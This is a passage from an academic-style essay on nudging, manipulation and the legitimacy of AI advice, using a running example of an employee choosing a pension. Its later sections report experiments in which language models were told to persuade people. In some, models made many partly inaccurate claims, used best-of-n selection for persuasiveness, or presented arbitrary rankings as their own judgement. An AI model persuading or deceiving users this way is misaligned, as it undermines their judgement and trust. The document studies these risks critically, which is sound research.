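Parmer's most difficult case involves a ranking, the order of names on a ballot paper. Candidates at the top often gain some votes from their position. Suppose that this is because some voters choose the first name. If asked whether being first was a reason to elect anybody, these voters would probably say no. Parmer therefore accepts that this is not a good rule for them to reason with, even if the order happened to track the candidates' quality. Someone who reads down a list until she reaches a plan that meets her own standards is doing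 something much more defensible. Yet if the first plan meets them, she clicks on the same plan as someone who picked it for being first, and nobody could tell the two apart from a record of clicks.

Parmer doesn't think this makes nudging harmless. A grocer might put high-profit snacks by the entrance and better snacks, at about the same price, by the tills. Many shoppers take the first snack that is good enough, which is a reasonable way to buy a snack, and the grocer profits because they do. He uses their judgement for his own ends, which Parmer regards as a particularly pernicious form of manipulation. Because this kind of shaping relies on people's judgement, "bypassing" misdescribes it, though the word does fit the subliminal message.

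Advice can exploit good reasoning in the same way. Believing a relevant expert is usually a good rule. Parmer's example is Dr Smog, an expert who says on national television that smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. A viewer who thinks a cigarette company pays Dr Smog's salary will refuse to believe him, just as a shopper who distrusts the grocer may walk on to the tills. To resist the influence, both need some idea of whose interests it serves. The viewer has one advantage, because Dr Smog has made a claim that other experts can publicly show to be false.

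### Control and simplified values

Some writers on technology make a stronger charge than Hausman and Welch do. White (2024), in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, calls it the *control argument*. Its premises are that some stimuli capture attention automatically and people can't prevent it, that feeds, apps and targeted adverts capture attention in this way, and that a sustained loss of control over attention is harmful. The conclusion is that these technologies are harmful.

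White thinks this argument misunderstands attention. It assumes a sharp division between attention that people direct towards their goals and attention that a striking stimulus captures. More recently, psychologists have held that past experience, rewards and motivation also affect attention. People may even get better at ignoring a distraction they have met many times.

The weak results of online advertising also count against the idea that users are helpless. White reports that about a third of clicks on display adverts are fraudulent or accidental, and that the click-through rate for banner adverts fell from 44% in 1994 to under 1%. A 2013 study of more than a million customers found that online adverts had little or no effect on people aged 20 to 40.

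This is good evidence against the claim that people cannot resist. It does little to weaken Hausman and Welch's objection, which doesn't require a nudge to be irresistible. The evidence also comes from adverts, which usually interrupt what someone is doing. A search ranking or a default is part of the task itself, so people may not treat it as something to ignore.

White still thinks these systems do harm, but by changing what people value. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls it *value capture* when a simple measure replaces a richer value in someone's thinking. For example, a person who cares about her health buys a fitness tracker and ends up caring about her daily step count, which leaves out sleep, diet and stress. In *value collapse*, the measure then guides her attention, so she stops noticing experiences that might have shown her what it leaves out. She can still look beyond the number,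 but she is no longer motivated to.

White's experimental support for this is fairly thin. In one study, people learned to associate a colour with money, and the colour later slowed them down on a different task, where it was irrelevant to what they were looking for. So rewards can redirect attention, but the study falls far short of showing that counting followers changes someone's idea of friendship. White accepts that the laboratory conditions don't adequately reflect life online.

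If value capture does happen, it also complicates Enoch's test. A user might choose entirely for herself and in line with what she now cares about, even though a system narrowed those concerns years earlier. Enoch acknowledges that deep commitments change and that some of these changes may not be fully autonomous, but he doesn't pursue the point.

Explicit direction can simplify values too. Suppose the assistant tells Dana every month that her pension scores 82 out of 100. This is an explicit statement, so she can ask what the score leaves out, such as whether she could withdraw the money early. She could ask the same question about the "Good, Better, Best" labels on Sunstein's choice engine. White would worry that someone who has spent years trying to raise her score may no longer want to ask what it leaves out.

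## Who controls the influence: two political views

Political writers ask who can stop an influence, as well as whether it bypasses one person's judgement. Suppose the company behind Dana's assistant steers thousands of employees into Plan K, and K turns out to be a bad plan. Somebody outside the company has to notice and make it change. Some writers think shaping is more dangerous here, because the public can see and contest an open order much more easily than a rearranged list. Others think the difference between shaping and directing matters far less than one company's power to influence so many people.

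### Taxes, bans and softer methods

In *Paternalism and Psychology*, the economist Glaeser (2006) divides paternalism into hard and soft. Hard paternalism uses taxes and bans. Soft paternalism is the libertarian kind that Thaler and Sunstein defend, and includes defaults and public campaigns. Glaeser thinks the public can monitor the hard kind much more easily. Voters can see how large a cigarette tax is and which activities the government has outlawed, and they can set limits in advance. Soft paternalism has to suit the situation and depends on creative wording, so it is hard to say when an official has gone too far. In the American debate over same-sex marriage, for example, he thinks people would find it easier to discuss the right size of a tax on such marriages than to write rules for what politicians may say about them.

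Hard paternalism also creates its own opponents. Smokers tend to oppose politicians who want to regulate tobacco, and drinkers were eager to end Prohibition. But a successful campaign against smoking wins support for the politician who leads it. Glaeser also worries that if a government becomes good at persuasion, it will use the skill for other purposes. For example, a government running a campaign to make people save more might start hinting that the opposition party would cause inflation.

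According to *Daniel Hausman*, socialscience.international's summary of his work, Hausman and Welch suggest that citizens may find it easier to monitor openly coercive policies than covert nudges. They add that a representative government should treat citizens as people who direct their own lives, and so should be reluctant to influence them except by rational persuasion.

These arguments support the case against shaping less than they seem to. Most of Glaeser's examples are warnings, campaigns and political speeches, which are explicit direction. If he is right about them, influence through words is hard to control. A default can be as easy to check as a tax, since anyone with a copy of an employer's form can see whether it enrols people automatically. The public can monitor a tax because it is a fixed quantity that applies to everyone in the same way. The same is true of many defaults,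 but not of personalised rankings or private conversations with a chatbot. Hausman and Welch compare nudges with coercion, so their point about monitoring doesn't show that citizens could monitor an assistant's advice to Dana any better than its lists.

### Influence without legislation

In *The Institutional Consequences of Nudging*, Lepenies and Małecka (2015) complain that the debate has focused almost entirely on the person who nudges and the person being nudged, and they examine institutions instead. They point out that most nudges do not belong to the legal system, which they define as a society's codified legal norms. An agency can send reminders, simplify a form or tell people what their neighbours do without new legislation. They think this helps explain why officials like nudges, which need no parliamentary debate and take effect sooner. Being outside the legal system also makes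 nudges less visible and harder to contest.

They want public scrutiny for two reasons. Some nudges aim to help people get what they want, and officials can misjudge what that is. Others serve social goals such as raising the number of organ donors, and in a democracy officials should not choose those goals alone.

This rests on a contrast between two models of law. In "law-as-normative", people must know what the law requires, and they either treat that requirement as a reason to act or refuse. In "law-as-instrumental", officials change the setting in which people decide, which can work even if people only react automatically. Graphic warnings on cigarette packets involve both. The manufacturer prints the picture because a law requires it, but the smoker reacts only to the picture. Lepenies and Małecka fear that a society governed mainly through instrumental law would lose the chance to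 debate and choose its own rules.

Sunstein answers such criticism by saying that nudges are often conspicuous and that officials should announce and defend them. He and Thaler appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a government should be able to defend its principles in public. Lepenies and Małecka reply that Rawls meant this to apply mainly to the first principles of justice. Rawls also pictured citizens as rational, autonomous people to whom the state owes a justification. A policy that relies on people's automatic reactions is hard to reconcile with that view of citizens, even if a minister announces it.

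They want to tie nudges visibly to the legal system, so that citizens can reflect on and debate the influences they are under. But they acknowledge that legislation already commonly sets one kind of nudge, the defaults for pensions and organ donation. Their argument is therefore awkward to use against shaping in particular, because defaults are the standard example of shaping. Reminders and messages about what neighbours do, which address people in words, are mostly not set by legislation.

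### Fuller's requirements

In *The Morality of Law*, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller told a parable about a king who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. For example, the king decides cases one at a time without any general rule, and he keeps his rules secret. Fuller drew a requirement for governing by rules from each failure, including that rules must be general and that the lawmaker must publish them, which lawyers call promulgation. He reasoned that governing by rules treats people as responsible agents who can understand a rule, follow it and answer for breaking it, which they cannot do if the rule is secret.

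Nudges fit poorly with both requirements. A government can't expect drivers to obey a speed limit it keeps secret. But a canteen that puts low-calorie food at eye level will influence customers who have never heard of the policy, so it has no practical need to publish it. The arrangement of the food also isn't a general rule, because it doesn't tell any class of people to do anything. Personalisation makes the problem worse, because a system that shows every employee a different list of pensions has no single arrangement to publish.

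*Formal Legality for Nudges* (2025) accepts that government nudges are in tension with Fuller's principle and argues that two steps can resolve it. The first revises the principle in light of the psychological findings that inspired nudging. The second adjusts the separate requirements to produce a special legality principle for nudges. This principle might require the canteen to publish its shelving policy, even though no customer needs to read it. Journalists and opposition politicians could then read the policy, which would restore some of the value of promulgation, but the shelf still would not be something customers obey or disobey.

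According to *Nudging and the Safeguards of the Rule of Law*, governments do not yet systematically examine which nudges need safeguards such as parliamentary control, judicial review and a test of proportionality. The paper proposes a "de minimis" rule, inspired by the European Court of Human Rights, to exempt trivial cases. A picture of a fly in a urinal, which improves men's aim, is one such case. An organ donation default is probably important enough to need a parliamentary debate.

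In *Is Nudging Really Extra-Legal?*, Cserne questions the premise that nudges are outside the law. He identifies two opposing arguments for it. Nudges may seem too soft to be law, because law commands, while people can ignore a nudge much as they can ignore what Hobbes called counsel. Or they may seem too crude, because law gives people a reason to act and leaves them able to disobey, while some nudges trick them into doing what the regulator wants.

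Cserne thinks legality comes in degrees. The central case of law is guiding responsible people by rules. Manipulative nudges are far from that, but so is much of modern regulation. He mentions an EU policy document that aims at the "efficient management of migration flows", which does not seem to treat people as responsible individuals. Lawyers still treat such regulation as law, and they can use human rights and proportionality to control it. Fuller himself left an unfinished project, called eunomics, on the many ways of ordering a society, including contract, mediation and managerial direction, each with its own standards. Nudging might have its own standards too. Cserne concludes that nudges are neither always legal nor typically extra-legal.

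This is a good answer to the claim that law cannot govern nudges. It is a weaker answer to Lepenies and Małecka, who largely object that officials in practice nudge people without legislating.

### Bringing a power to nudge under control

Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, takes the political worry more seriously than most defenders of nudging do. He calls it *alien control*, which exists when someone has the power to influence another person's life and that person does not control this power. The idea comes from republican political theory, especially Philip Pettit's work. Suppose a man who wants to eat less sugar gives his partner the key to his sweet cupboard, on the understanding that he can have it back at a day's notice. His partner interferes with his choices by locking the cupboard, but the man controls the interference and so remains free. On this view, uncontrolled power makes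 people unfree even if its holder never uses it. The usual defence of nudging, that Dana can always untick the box, is therefore not enough for republicans.

Critics say that nudges can never be transparent enough for people to control them. Schmidt replies that this depends on how much transparency control requires, and he adopts Bovens's standard that a watchful person should be able, with reasonable effort, to detect a particular nudge and understand its purpose. He thinks requiring everyone to notice every nudge would be too demanding, but that announcing a general type of policy is not enough, since a government could announce that it was using subliminal messages and still leave everyone unable to spot one. If openness makes some nudges less effective, he would accept that.

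By this standard, nudges compare well with other policies. Few European shoppers could explain how subsidies and tariffs affect the price of their vegetables, and few drivers know the safety rules behind the design of their cars. Switching pensions from opt-in to opt-out is easier to understand than either of these policies.

Transparency alone is not control, so Schmidt also wants elections, courts and regulators, and a public that questions what the government does, mostly through specialised groups such as consumer organisations. Citizens can stay in control without intervening all the time, just as a rider who lets a horse go where it likes is still in control as long as she could pull on the reins.

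The argument works well for a canteen, where a watchful customer can see that the salad is at eye level and guess why. It is much harder to apply to software. However watchful Dana is, she can't tell from her own list whether her colleagues got the same one, or whether today's order depends on what she clicked yesterday. Schmidt sees personalisation partly as an advantage, because people could choose which default applies to them, but Dana could control only the personalisation she knows about. So he shows that a government can nudge people without dominating them, but a hypernudge will often fail to meet his standard.

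### Three objections at two scales

In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar (2021) shift attention from the method of influence to the power behind it. They use "Automated Influence" to mean using AI to collect and analyse people's data and then target them with interventions meant to change their behaviour. Such influence can be covert or explicit, and it includes adverts, search results, feeds and recommendations. They take three common objections to it and compare two versions of each. The *interactional* version concerns what an influencer does to one person, and the *structural* version concerns the social arrangements that all these interactions produce.

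The first objection concerns privacy. Suppose a company uses many people's data to build a model that predicts sexuality from music, podcast and browsing habits, then applies it to a user who has revealed these habits but not his sexuality. The one-to-one objection is that this is his data and only he should control it. Benn and Lazar doubt this, because a record of what he did on a website is also a record of the website's service, so both sides have some claim to it. The inference also depends on data about other people, which he has no right to control. And they see nothing wrong with merely drawing a conclusion from fairly obtained facts, though acting on it may be wrong.

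Consent is not enough to make the individual version work. A model may need only one user in five to share everything. It can then profile a person who picks a more private service from the minimum she still reveals, such as details of her browser, so withholding the rest gains her almost nothing. Her only real alternative is to stay off the internet, which few people can reasonably do, so her agreement means little.

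The structural version starts from the incentive to record everything. Companies that profit from behavioural data have a reason to sell doorbells, speakers and televisions that collect more of it, and someone can then combine the data. Uber's founder used to show off a display called "God View", which revealed the location of everyone using an Uber. Benn and Lazar argue that a society becomes less free and less equal when a few people can watch everyone else, even if most people never suffer any consequences.

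Benn and Lazar make a similar argument about exploitation, which they define as using an advantage in knowledge, power or resources to get someone to agree to terms that person would otherwise reject. This hardly describes what happens to a single user, whose data is worth almost nothing. They compare users to millions of people who each own one piece of a priceless jigsaw, with many duplicates of every piece. No single seller has much of a complaint against a collector who buys a full set cheaply without saying what it is worth, then spends a fortune putting it together.

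As a group, however, users have produced enormously valuable data, and companies have near-total control over how to use it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, executives at Apple and Google, not elected officials, decided how to weigh privacy against public health when using the companies' location data. Users acting together would have demanded more control. But personalised feeds leave them with less common ground, and the companies encourage them to see every problem as a matter of individual choice.

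Benn and Lazar agree with those who deny that manipulation must be hidden. They think it is more serious when it is more likely to succeed and when it leads to a much worse choice. By that measure, most targeted advertising does each person little harm, because it seldom works and little is at stake. They worry instead about *stochastic manipulation*, which has a low chance of changing any one person's behaviour but a noticeable effect on a group. Moving a population by a fraction of a percentage point can decide a vote. The "Amazon Prime" badge may help each customer who follows it while their combined purchases put Amazon's competitors out of business.

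Benn and Lazar argue that a manipulation that was unlikely to work wrongs its victim less than a near-certain one does. Suppose someone tries an unlikely manipulation on twenty-five people and it works on one. Failed attempts are usually not much less wrong than successful ones. So if the one success were as serious as a near-certain manipulation, the other twenty-four people would have complaints nearly that serious. This is implausible, so Benn and Lazar conclude that the one success must be less serious. The greater harm is political, because a few people gain the means to influence whole populations, and citizens who suspect one another of being remotely controlled stop deliberating in good faith, even if the suspicion is exaggerated. Only the companies know how well the influence works. Benn and Lazar compare this to a contaminated water supply that only one private company can test,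 when that company keeps the results to itself.

All three arguments lead to the conclusion that power arising from private business can be legitimate only through the consent of the people it affects, and that individual consent does little to justify these arrangements. Benn and Lazar call this a crisis of legitimacy. They don't claim to know how to resolve it. Each problem seems to call for a more powerful central authority, but technology companies are unaccountable, and governments already have too much power over their citizens, have authority only within their borders and are bad at regulating technology.

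Their case for playing down individual complaints depends on the evidence about advertising available in 2021. If an assistant that talks with Dana for an hour about her pension is much more likely to change her mind than a banner advert is, then by their own measure the assistant wrongs her more seriously if it manipulates her. The structural objection would still hold, but it would no longer make the personal one seem minor.

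### Unequal defences

Benn and Lazar mostly treat users as one group facing the companies. Christiano, in *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, focuses more on differences among users. The same message can manipulate one person and help another. When he buys academic books online, the recommendations barely affect him because he knows the field. He then imagines needing medical treatment, knowing little about medicine and having to decide fast. A recommender run by someone who wants to sell him the most expensive treatment might almost make the choice for him.

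Nearly everyone is short of information about politics. Christiano borrows a principle from economics, that people gather information until more of it isn't worth the effort. This is sensible, but where they stop depends on how much they picked up without seeking it, from school, friends and work. He illustrates this with a model of two groups who mostly talk among themselves. Employers, who include lawyers and other professionals, have to understand law and politics to do their jobs, and they learn more from one another. Employees do simple work, follow orders and have no union. They get much of their political information from television and social media and lack the tools to assess it.

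The money behind political messages comes disproportionately from the rich, whose interests differ from those of many people who receive them. Algorithms that target messages can therefore deepen political inequality even when everyone has an equal vote. Small effects matter here as well. If a recommendation gives each of 10 million people a one-in-a-thousand chance of buying something, it produces 10,000 sales. (Christiano writes ".001 percent", which would produce only 100.)

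Christiano's model is deliberately simple, and he admits that research on how algorithms affect political participation is at an early stage. But it accounts for the fact that some people are better protected than others against the same influence, which arguments about method leave out. Dana's colleague in the legal department might untick Plan K within seconds while Dana leaves it ticked, even though the form's design is the same for both. He proposes changing economic life so that more people acquire political knowledge, which would help them against both misleading lists and misleading advice.

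Christiano also doubts that algorithms are distinctively opaque. He doesn't know how a newspaper chooses its adverts or how a bookshop owner decides which books to display. He thinks only the amount of data, the precision and the speed are new. He seems to dismiss the concern about opacity too quickly, because everyone who passes a bookshop sees the same window, whereas precise targeting removes the shared experience that Koralus thinks the public needs in order to object.

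### Governments and firms

Some arguments against government nudging are weaker when a firm does the nudging. Hausman and Welch appeal to the respect that a representative government owes its citizens, but a company doesn't represent its customers. Lepenies and Małecka object that officials who nudge can avoid parliamentary debate, but a company doesn't need parliament's approval to reorder a list. Bresciani and Zullo, in *Governing by Nudging*, examine which ethical criticisms of nudging can become constitutional arguments. Constitutions mainly restrain states, so even a successful constitutional argument may not apply to the company behind Dana's assistant.

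Glaeser's comparison carries over better. A price is as visible as a tax, so customers who dislike a price rise know what to complain about. If a company earns the same extra money by moving a profitable product to the top of a list, few customers will notice.

Schmidt gives three replies to the usual argument for worrying less about firms, which is that customers can leave. First, a customer who leaves tells the company very little about what to change, and it may respond with more aggressive marketing. Second, customers can't object to nudges they don't recognise. Third, a nudge that works brings in sales, so the market rewards the company for keeping it. The third reply is the most damaging to the argument because it applies even where competition is fierce. If putting Plan K first earns more commission, every rival has a reason to do the same. The threat of losing customers should still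 restrain influence that annoys people, such as a prompt that reappears every day, but it does much less to restrain influence they don't notice.

Leaving is also often harder than it sounds. Dana's employer chose the assistant, so she may not be able to switch without changing jobs. Ruehle argues in *The Moral Permissibility of Digital Nudging in the Workplace* that digital nudges can expose employees to arbitrary domination, and that organisations should have to justify them. Ordinary users are not much better off. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) observes that platforms govern people who get a contract in return, but no membership or representation.

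The worry about uncontrolled power therefore applies to firms at least as strongly as to governments. Schmidt concludes that people who fear domination should want more government nudging, if it is transparent and democratic. A government could replace a company's nudges by requiring plain cigarette packets, regulate them by demanding stricter privacy defaults, or counteract them by adding traffic-light labels to food. Sometimes the threat of regulation would be enough. Benn and Lazar would distrust a plan that gave governments access to everyone's data, but most of these measures don't require it, just as a regulator can ban preselected boxes without knowing who Dana is.

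### Open advice to a billion people

A company could resolve every complaint about hidden shaping and have a billion people relying on its assistant. The assistant would give advice in plain words, explain its reasons, disclose any commission and save each conversation for the user.

This company would still fail Benn and Lazar's test. If its advice changes the decision of one user in a hundred, it has changed ten million decisions. Only the company can see the overall pattern, because each user sees a single conversation. The company alone also decides what the assistant recommends about pensions or how it describes a proposed law. Good behaviour is not enough either, at least on the republican account Schmidt uses, because the company could change the assistant's instructions next week and its users would have no say.

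Publishing the instructions would help, but it would not be enough. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that the "constitutions" AI companies write for their models may improve procedure but lack a credible link to any political community that could authorise them. It calls for binding public law and ways for the people affected to contest the rules. On this view, the company could gain legitimacy only by giving up some of its control.

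One might object that the test is too demanding, since a popular encyclopedia also influences millions of people who never voted for its editors, and few would call it illegitimate. But its readers all see the same article, its editors don't need to study them individually, and they can easily consult something else. This suggests that legitimacy is a matter of degree. A company that kept little data about its users, shared the overall pattern of its advice with outsiders and faced real competition would have less power to justify. Benn and Lazar's test is therefore more useful for comparing arrangements than for finding one that passes. They might not welcome the competition, though, since they fear a race to the bottom and think that only very large companies can currently enforce common standards.

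Someone who cares mainly about power must still consider the method. The complaint about the water supply is that only one company can test it. Users can at least save and compare what the assistant tells them, but they may never learn that it moved Plan K up some lists and not others. Open advice doesn't make the company's power legitimate, but it gives people who want to challenge that power some evidence to start from, if current law and auditing practice let them collect it.

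## The case that explicit AI direction is the greater danger

There is a serious argument that advice is more dangerous than shaping, even though advice leaves a record. An assistant can respond to a person's objections, and a list can't. If Dana scrolls past Plan K because it would lock up her money until she retires, the list stays the same, but if she tells an assistant, it can answer that worry and any others she raises. She may assume that the assistant has no stake in her choice. She also gets one answer where she would once have compared nine plans, and she may choose K simply because the assistant said so.

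These are claims about how people behave, and the evidence is much better for some of them than for others.

### What a conversation adds

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK each talked with one of 19 language models about a political issue. The researchers told the model which side to argue. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. A control group had no persuasive conversation. A typical conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

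Some participants instead read a 200-word message written by a model. Hackenburg and colleagues report that these messages moved people by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote them and 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same models moved people 2.9 and 3.6 points further, or about 50% more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

So replying to people does help, though a page of text alone produced most of the effect. Adapting to the person helped much less. Giving the models information about each participant added an average of 0.43 of a point across the three methods tested. The number of facts mattered more. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models that appealed to the listener's moral values did worse than those given only that basic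 instruction.

The evidence became less accurate as the models supplied more of it, which makes it less reassuring that people were responding to evidence. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, fact-checking rated 62% of its claims as accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system combining all the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points if they had started out opposed. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and about 30% of them would be inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims seems to matter more, and hardly anyone will look up 22 claims in the middle of a chat.

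Persuasiveness is also easy to add. At each turn, the researchers had a model draft at least 12 replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the participant's mind most. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, matching a far larger version of GPT-4o. The procedure doesn't reward replies for giving the listener good reasons, which makes it close to what Klenk calls careless influence.

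The companion study in *Nature* found smaller effects on people's choice of president, which is harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes how Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, mostly among people who had opposed that candidate, and about a third of the change lasted a month. The effect reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where people presumably had weaker views. Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote. Although this is measured on a different scale, the gap suggests that AI chatbots may be more persuasive than political advertising.

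Not every experiment finds that conversation makes AI more persuasive. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, AI messages shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but neither tailoring nor interaction did demonstrably better than a single generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier studies with contrary results were smaller, so this study is probably the better guide to whether a modest difference exists.

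There is some evidence that the effects go beyond opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that talking with an AI had sizable effects on whether people signed up to a political cause. The researchers counted only participants who completed every step of signing, and anyone could drop out along the way.

All of this evidence comes from people who had agreed to take part in a study, and in the *Nature* experiments they knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out. Outside a study, few people may want to argue with a machine about housing policy for nine minutes. That limit seems less important for Dana, who opened the conversation because she needed a pension. A more serious gap is that none of these experiments included a group whose choices the researchers influenced by ordering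 a list. They therefore show that explicit direction is strong, but not that it is stronger than shaping. Experiments on eBook shopping and on autocomplete do compare the two modes.

### One answer, from a source that seems neutral

A search engine returns a page of links, while an answer box or a voice assistant returns a single reply. Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) treat the single reply as a new form of influence in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, which reports three experiments with 1,736 Americans. They used an Australian election so that participants would start out undecided, and gave them basic information about the two candidates for prime minister.

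Researchers had earlier suggested that biased search rankings influence people because they trust what algorithms produce. If so, ranked lists benefit from that trust as well as chatbots. But someone reading a biased page of results can still open the fifth link and find a rival view, while someone who hears a single answer has to think of the rival view herself.

Part of a chatbot's influence depends on its reputation for neutrality. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who came to see a chatbot as politically biased rated it as less persuasive, by about 0.3 of a standard deviation under the stronger of two treatments. They also became less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again. This supports the critics of AI advice, but it also suggests disclosure as a remedy. If Dana learns that the assistant earns a commission on Plan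 K, she will probably give its recommendation less weight.

### When it is reasonable to do as one is told

People are sometimes right to defer, as most do when they take a pharmacist's word about which medicines not to mix. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of why deference can be justified, mainly in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986).

Ordinary advice gives a person one more reason to weigh, but Raz argued that a directive from a legitimate authority *replaces* some of the weighing. Suppose two people take a dispute to an arbitrator. She should decide it on the reasons that already apply to them. Once she has ruled, they shouldn't weigh her ruling alongside those reasons, because she has already counted them. If they reopen the question whenever they disagree with her, there was no point in asking her to decide it.

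Following a directive instead of weighing the reasons oneself needs a justification. For Raz, the normal one is that people are likely to act better on the reasons that already apply to them if they follow the directive than if they work the matter out for themselves. The same source can therefore have authority over one person and not another. A government's rules on drug safety may bind most people but give an expert pharmacologist little reason to defer. Raz also made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well.

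Dana's assistant could pass this test on some questions. It will probably do the tedious arithmetic of comparing thirty years of fees across nine plans better than she would. But if the commission determines the answer, the assistant is no longer basing its answer on her reasons, and following the assistant serves her only where its maker's interests happen to match her own. Whether an adviser passes Raz's test depends on facts such as its record and what it bases its answers on. Dana mostly has impressions, and an assistant that is excellent on fees and poor on tax may sound equally confident about both.

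Raz's account also distinguishes two dangers that the argument against AI direction tends to conflate. In the political experiments, people seem to have responded to what looked like reasons, so any mistake they made was to believe bad evidence. Someone who takes Plan K only because the assistant said so has not considered the evidence. Giving people better facts would help with the first problem but do little for the second.

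### Advice that worked without impressing anyone

One experiment comes close to Dana's situation. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 Americans who had invested in shares to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but unnamed, and the researchers chose them so that any order was defensible. Participants then discussed their ranking with an AI, which argued for its own ranking, and ranked the companies again.

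The researchers rotated the AI's ranking through the six possible orders and told the model to present whichever came up as its own judgement. The ranking therefore reflected no expertise and, by Raz's test, did not merit deference, yet 47.1% of participants changed their rankings.

The experiment varied two kinds of personalisation separately. Matching the AI's manner to the participant's personality had no reliable effect. But when the AI had details of the participant's age, job, income, household and values, and tied its arguments to them, 59.2% of participants changed their rankings, compared with 35.0% when it lacked those details. They also moved further towards the AI's ranking. The recommendation, the evidence and the six-step order of the argument were the same in both cases.

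Rahman and colleagues then asked people to rate the AI in seven ways, including its intelligence, the correctness of its advice and two kinds of trust. They found no detectable difference between people who had received the tailored arguments and people who had not, though a study of this size could have missed small differences. A company that watched only its satisfaction scores would probably not notice what the tailoring had done.

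Participants noticed some influence, rating the AI's effect on them at an average of 5.20 out of 7 with tailored arguments and 4.46 without them. Rahman and colleagues ask whether awareness is enough to protect people. Their result can't quite settle that, because participants gave these ratings after the second ranking, when anyone who had just changed their mind had an obvious reason to say they were influenced. Warning people beforehand might work differently.

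Less experienced investors felt more influenced than experienced ones. More of them also changed their rankings (52.0% against 38.6%), though that difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. If the difference is real, it complicates any simple view of deference, because beginners have the most to gain from a good adviser but are the least able to recognise a bad one.

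The finding should be treated with caution, because nobody's savings were at stake and the tailored arguments made no detectable difference to how likely people said they were to invest in each company. It is also surprising, given the tiny effect of personalisation on political opinions. The results probably differ because people's income and age affect which shares suit them but are less directly relevant to whether a policy is right. If so, personalised advice will have the most influence on the personal decisions that people most often bring to an assistant.

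Because the facts stayed the same, the tailoring worked through emphasis, much as the pointed hotel descriptions did in the study by Halimeh and colleagues. A saved transcript would contain the whole argument, but someone who read only that transcript would see just a relevant, rather thoughtful case. They would need to read many others to find out that the AI had argued just as warmly for all six rankings.

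### People who ask for instructions

In experiments, researchers instruct a model to persuade people, but in ordinary use people often ask a model to tell them what to do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week of December 2025. Claude.ai is the consumer chatbot of Anthropic, the AI company where Sharma and McCain worked. The team used other Claude models to rate the conversations, so that no researcher read a user's messages, and checked a sample of the ratings against human judgements.

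They call a person *disempowered* in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Since a transcript seldom shows any of this, they mostly measured the potential for it. Severe potential was rare, at roughly 1 conversation in 1,300 for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's own summary. At 100 million conversations a day, the rate for distorted beliefs would still mean about 76,000 such conversations daily.

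In the cases involving actions, Claude most often supplied a complete script, and less often gave outright commands. People asked what to say to a partner or relative, and Claude gave them the exact words, sometimes with emojis and a note on how many hours to wait before sending. Many seem to have sent the text unchanged and come back for the next one. In about 50 cases, people had sent such messages and often regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". In Enoch's terms, they had kept their sovereignty, since they asked for the words and sent them themselves, but the messages did not express their own commitments.

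Anthropic stresses that users sought these answers and rarely pushed back, so the problem came from people handing over their judgement and Claude going along with it, rather than from Claude pushing them around. Users' approval makes the problem harder to fix, because a company that trained its model on approval alone would have little reason to discourage this behaviour. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average where people showed signs of having acted against their values, but people who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly.

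Sharma and colleagues don't condemn deference itself. A patient defers to a doctor, and a driver who relies on satellite navigation loses nothing important by forgetting how to navigate by the stars. Their concern is whether the person ends up with false beliefs or with choices that aren't her own. Raz's exception fits the results well. The potential for disempowerment was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, and below 1% in software development. Few people think it important to debug their code in their own way, but most would want a break-up message to be theirs, even if somebody else could write a better one.

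Treating Claude as an authority was uncommon, and its severe form, in which people submitted to it as a master or a god, appeared in about 1 in 3,900 conversations. But signs of actual harm were considerably more frequent when people did treat it as an authority. This is a correlation, and people in distress may be more likely both to submit and to come to harm. The study also covers only one company's product and examines each conversation separately. It is good evidence that the danger is real and concentrated in personal matters, but without a comparison group of people who took their cues from a feed, it can't show whether a feed would have harmed the same people less.

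### Orders and prompts on a driver's phone

Dana can close the assistant and pick a plan herself. Some people can't opt out so easily, including workers who take their instructions from an app, an arrangement researchers call *algorithmic management*. Ride-hailing drivers experience both modes of influence, often within the same hour.

Susser and colleagues describe how Uber tried to keep its drivers on the road before 2019. Uber treated drivers as independent contractors, so in theory it couldn't order them to work as an employer could. Instead, it sent messages to drivers who tried to log off. A driver might read that demand was very high and she shouldn't stop now, or that she was $10 away from making $330. The second message drew on people's attachment to goals, even though the goal was arbitrary. Uber also lined up the next trip before the current one had ended, much as a streaming service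 starts the next episode.

Alongside these prompts, Uber had rules backed by a penalty. It could remove drivers from the app for poor ratings, which is close to being sacked for someone who lives on the fares.

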